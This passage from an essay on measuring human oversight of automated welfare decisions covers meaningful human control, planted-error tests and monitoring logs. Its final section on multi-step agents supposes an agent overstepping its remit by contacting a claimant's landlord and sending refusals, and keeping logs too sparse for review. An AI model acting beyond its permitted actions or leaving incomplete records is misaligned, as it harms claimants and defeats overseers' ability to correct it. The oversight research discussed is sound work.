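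But these cases also benefited people other than the claimants. OQ's case gave others a way to challenge scores, and CK's led the Austrian regulator to warn a whole industry. Regulators can also impose penalties without the affected person going through a long court case. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* reports that the Berlin data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain an automated refusal of a credit card. Such a fine does not by itself get the applicant a card, but it gives other banks a reason to prepare proper explanations.

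Court cases are also a biased sample, because they leave out people whose bank corrects a mistake after one phone call and people who never ask for an explanation. To find out whether the rights work, a regulator would need to count how many people received an automated refusal, how many asked why, how many got a usable answer and how many then got a different decision. If 1,000 people are refused, 20 ask, 10 get a clear answer and 2 are approved, the right has helped two people directly. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 1,000 refusals were wrong.

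## Whether human oversight can be measured directly

A benefits office could find out how many of its refusals are wrong by having experienced staff decide a random sample of the claims again, without seeing the system's recommendations. Comparing their answers with the original decisions would also show whether the official's review made things better or worse, and the office wouldn't need an explainability score for any of this. But the comparison wouldn't show why the official missed a mistake. She might have lacked the information, time, authority or will to correct it. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers have tried to list what a person needs in order to control an AI system, and the office could use their lists to decide what else to measure.

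### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature but not with the humidity.

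An image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies failed this condition because it had learned to detect snow, which appeared in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The benefits office could test tracking with pairs of claims that differ only in where the money came from. Under its rules, €500 in wages counts as income but a €500 loan does not. If the system recommends refusing both claims, it does not track the rule about loans. A faithful explanation might help an engineer discover this, as in the snow example, but the system would still fail the tracking condition until somebody changed it.

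The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that other people may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. This case fails the condition because no one person understands both.

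The same could happen in the benefits office. The company's engineers might know that the system counts loans as income but assume that officials will correct for it. The official might accept that she answers for each refusal but believe that the system applies the loan rule. An explanation could correct her belief, but it would not make the engineers feel responsible for Dana.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot safely deal with cyclists could remain under control if it had its own lane. Similarly, the office could keep claims with unexplained deposits away from the system. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee good decisions. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, and so is an office that deliberately uses a system to refuse people it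 should pay. The office therefore has to measure harm as well as control.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues try to make the conditions practical with four properties:

1. Designers state explicitly where the system should and should not operate, on moral as well as technical grounds.
2. People and the system have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits.
3. People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
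4. Records link each of the system's actions to decisions by people who were aware of their responsibility.

Explanations help most with the second property, for example by revealing that the system and the official mean different things by "income". They help least with the third. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that nobody's responsibility should exceed their authority, and nobody's authority should exceed their ability. They give the example of a hiring manager who has the final say but just signs off the AI's recommendations. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, Dana's official can check 200 claims in her 40 hours. She has authority over 1,000 claims and signs 1,000 letters, so her authority and responsibility are each five times her ability.

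*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a model for automated driving that evaluates the tracing condition by scoring how much meaningful control each person involved could exert. Such a score could identify a driver or official whose role is a formality. It does not measure whether people actually exercise the control they have, which the office also needs to know.

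### Four things an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a human overseer can reliably reduce risks only if she has causal power (she can change what happens), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation), self-control (she can decide on an action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (she wants to do the job properly). The table applies these conditions to the benefits office.

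| Condition | How the official might lack it | What the office could check |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Her override sends the claim back to the same system, which refuses it again | How many of her overrides change the letter that the claimant receives |
| Epistemic access | She sees a risk score but no bank statement | Whether her file contains enough to reveal the mistake |
| Self-control | She is exhausted after 150 files | Whether she catches fewer mistakes late in the day |
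| Fitting intentions | Her bonus depends on how many files she closes | What her targets reward |

Sterz and colleagues call an override that changes nothing a "pseudo-option", and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work. The official might have a convincing explanation of Dana's refusal and still achieve nothing by pressing the button.

Sterz and colleagues also list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight. They expect explanations and other ways of making a system understandable to improve only epistemic access, whereas training could improve all four conditions. These expectations are based on reasoning, so they do not establish how much any factor helps. If they are correct, a system could score perfectly on explainability while the other three conditions remain unmet.

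Sterz and colleagues also require causal power, epistemic access and self-control for moral responsibility, so on their account effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If the official lacks any of those three conditions for responsibility, the office has no effective overseer and no good reason to blame her. Elish called this situation a moral crumple zone.

People seem to notice when they have no real choice. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less informed about the situation, and less causally linked to a drone crash, than participants with one. The office could therefore learn something by asking officials whether they think they can change decisions. But officials can feel in control when they aren't, so the office should compare their answers with what happened to their overrides.

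### Three goals and three layers

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by the harm it prevents, and distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to prevent it. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person finds faulty outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the AI do better together than either could alone.

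The benefits office should decide which of these it wants before it tests anyone. If it wants the official to take over all claims when the system stops working, she needs to be able to decide claims herself, and her ability to spot the system's mistakes hardly matters. If it expects synergy, it should measure both how many mistakes she catches and how often she leaves correct recommendations alone.

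Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into three layers.

| Layer | Who might do it in the benefits office | What they monitor | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The official | One recommendation at a time | Dana's decision, before the letter goes out |
| Systemic | An analyst and the company's engineers | Patterns over weeks, such as refusals of people who recently moved | The model, the workload or the kinds of claim the system handles |
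| Compliance | A compliance officer | Complaints, appeals and legal duties | Whether the office may continue to use the system |

The layers have to communicate. If the official corrects Dana's refusal but has no way to report the loan problem, the system will make the same mistake again. Gaube and colleagues tried out a template for documenting oversight arrangements in four fields, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. In the hiring case, writing down who did what revealed that two people officially shared the oversight, so each might leave it to the other. A template can expose such a gap before anyone is harmed, but it can't establish that the people named in it catch mistakes.

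### Planting errors

The office could add old claims to the official's files to test how well she detects errors, as well as to give her feedback. It would attach a wrong recommendation to 50 of these claims and spread them over several weeks. A colleague would intercept the letters so that no claimant received one.

Suppose she overrides 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations, a catch rate of 60 per cent. With only 50 tests, luck could have moved this figure a long way. A common method for estimating the uncertainty, the Wilson interval, uses the observed share p, the number of tests n and a constant z, which is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval:

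[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.60 and n = 50, this is (0.638 ± 0.141) ÷ 1.077, or about 46 to 72 per cent. If she had caught 120 of 200, the interval would be narrower, at about 53 to 67 per cent. The office should therefore be slow to conclude that a colleague who caught 35 of 50 is better at the job.

The test must also include correct recommendations, or an official who overrode everything would get a perfect score. Suppose she sees 200 correct recommendations and overrides 10, or 5 per cent. Over a normal week, with 100 wrong recommendations and 900 correct ones, she would catch 60 mistakes and make 45 new ones. The office would make 915 correct decisions, compared with 900 if it accepted every recommendation. If her true catch rate were 46 per cent, the total would be only 901. At 72 per cent, it would be 927.

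Raising her catch rate by one percentage point corrects one more decision a week, but raising her rate of wrongful overrides by the same amount makes nine more decisions wrong. To learn whether she improves its overall accuracy, an office should therefore test her on more right recommendations than wrong ones.

Measuring accuracy still does not measure harm, the standard Gaube and colleagues set. In the earlier fairness example, the system's 100 mistakes were 70 refusals of entitled people and 30 approvals of people who were not entitled. Suppose the official catches 42 of the wrongful refusals and 18 of the wrongful approvals. In her 45 wrongful overrides, she approves 36 people who are not entitled and refuses 9 who are.

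| | System's recommendations | After the official's review |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled people refused | 70 | 37 |
| People not entitled but approved | 30 | 48 |
| All wrong decisions | 100 | 85 |

She reduces the number of wrong decisions by only 15 per cent, but nearly halves the number of entitled people who are refused. If those refusals lead to evictions, the total greatly understates the harm her review prevents. A finance ministry worried about overpayments might reach the opposite conclusion.

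The result also depends on which errors are planted. Suppose 25 of the 50 are claims with an obviously missing document and 25 have a loan like Dana's. If the official catches 24 of the first group and 6 of the second, her overall catch rate is still 60 per cent, but she has caught 96 per cent of the missing documents and only 24 per cent of the loans. The office should report the rate for each group separately and keep adding mistakes revealed by appeals to the test.

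### Time, appeals and repairs

A catch rate shows how well the official does, but the office needs other records to explain it. It can log how long she spends on each file and which documents she opens. It can also check her authority with a drill in which she reports a serious fault and a colleague times how long the letters take to stop.

Average time per file is easy to misread because different ways of checking might take the same total time but find very different mistakes. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often checked every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of mistake the AI was likely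 to make, examining borderline cases, or concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The office could use a planted-error test to find out which strategy works and whether its officials are avoiding the difficult files.

Appeals provide evidence from outside the office. Suppose the office refuses 300 people in one week, 20 of them appeal, and 12 win. The 60 per cent success rate is weak evidence about the other 280, who may have had weaker cases or may have given up. If the office makes its letters clearer, more people may appeal and win even though the decisions are no worse. The office should therefore publish the number of refusals and appeals alongside the success rate, and have staff reconsider a random sample of the refusals that were not appealed.

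The office should also record what it does after losing an appeal. After Dana wins, it could count how many other claimants with loans it finds and pays, and how many weeks pass before the system handles new loan claims correctly. Robodebt would have scored very badly on both counts, because the department kept averaging incomes after losing at the tribunal.

### Monitoring what people and machines do

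Planted errors require someone who knows the right answers. Researchers working on military drones have proposed an alternative called the Glass Box approach, which requires neither the right answers nor assumptions about the drone's internal workings. Before a mission, people turn values into norms and then into observable requirements, such as a flight path that never crosses a restricted zone. They then check whether the drone and its operators meet the requirements, including those for human procedures before and after the flight. Finally, they review any failures and revise the requirements or the system.

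The benefits office could require officials to open the bank statement before refusing anyone, phone the claimant if the source of a deposit is unknown, and give the appeal deadline in every letter. Its logs would then show that nobody phoned Dana. A tribunal could use this evidence even if the company refused to disclose anything about its model. The approach also covers the whole process, not just the part that an explanation of the risk score covers.

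Checking conduct against written norms can miss errors, because conduct can meet every norm and still be wrong. A drone can avoid a restricted zone but attack the wrong target, and an official can open a bank statement without reading it. The value of the check therefore depends heavily on who writes the norms. In one version for autonomous weapons, the designers interviewed people about their values but took the norms from existing operational rules, so they did not show that the approach can capture those values. More reliable checks can also take so long that they delay the operation, so the researchers suggest running some of them only at random intervals.

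### Whether these measures are just more proxies

A defender of explainability scores could fairly object that a catch rate is a proxy too, and that by Goodhart's law it will become less reliable once managers have a target to meet. The office could plant only obvious errors, warn officials when a test is coming, or make its appeals form hard to find. Even a sensible rule can distort behaviour. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must write a report after each override may stop overriding when they doubt they can justify it.

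But some proxies are much closer than others to what they stand for. When the official overrides a planted error, she does exactly what the office wants her to do with a real one. A deletion test scores an explanation that she may or may not use. To treat that score as evidence of oversight, the company must assume that the explanation is faithful, that she reads it, that it helps her recognise mistakes, and that she can then correct them. The experiments on explanations give good reason to doubt the third assumption in particular.

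Using several measures also makes cheating harder. An official who overrides everything will have a high catch rate but also a high rate of wrongful overrides. An office that discourages appeals will lose fewer of them, but re-examining a sample of unappealed refusals will reveal its mistakes. An independent auditor should choose the planted errors and the samples, so that the office cannot pick easy ones.

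The office has to choose and defend a threshold for the official's catch rate, just as it would for faithfulness scores, because more measurement will not show how good the official has to be. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much effectiveness is enough in a given setting, and Gaube and colleagues note that oversight requirements are hard to turn into criteria that regulators can test.

The office would also have to repeat its tests. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI get less practice, which can erode the expertise they need to oversee it. An official who catches 60 per cent of errors after ten years of deciding claims herself might catch fewer after three years of reviewing recommendations. Her successor may never have decided a claim without a recommendation.

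### Agents that act over many steps

So far the official has judged one recommendation per claim. An AI agent might instead read Dana's bank statement, sort her payments, search a tax database, contact her landlord, draft the refusal and send it. Suppose it takes 10 steps per claim and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the agent will get about 90 per cent of claims right (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904). It would be about as accurate as the original system, but its mistakes could be anywhere in 10,000 steps. An official who reviewed every step in 40 hours would have 14.4 seconds for each.

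Reviewing only the final letter would be quicker, but by then the landlord may already have heard that Dana is losing her support. A catch rate for agents therefore has to record when the official notices a mistake as well as whether she does. The office could plant a mistake at an early step, such as recording a loan as wages, and measure how often the official stops the agent before it does something she cannot undo. It could also count how many of the agent's earlier actions she reverses.

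The difficulty grows when several agents work together. Gaube and colleagues write that interactions between agents can produce behaviour that is hard to interpret, and that real-time oversight of such systems may be infeasible. They suggest that people may also need to build in limits before deployment. The benefits office could let an agent collect documents and draft letters but not contact landlords or send refusals. The official would then approve a few important actions instead of watching 10,000 steps, and the office could test the limits by instructing the agent to exceed them.

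Monitoring observable conduct works well for agents because software can check a log of 10,000 actions against written norms and pass the violations to a person. But the log must exist before anything goes wrong. Cranefield and Oren point out that an agent that may have to account for its actions must decide what information to keep. If the agent records only that Dana's income was €1,600, neither the official nor a tribunal can tell from the log that the agent had counted a loan as wages seven steps earlier.
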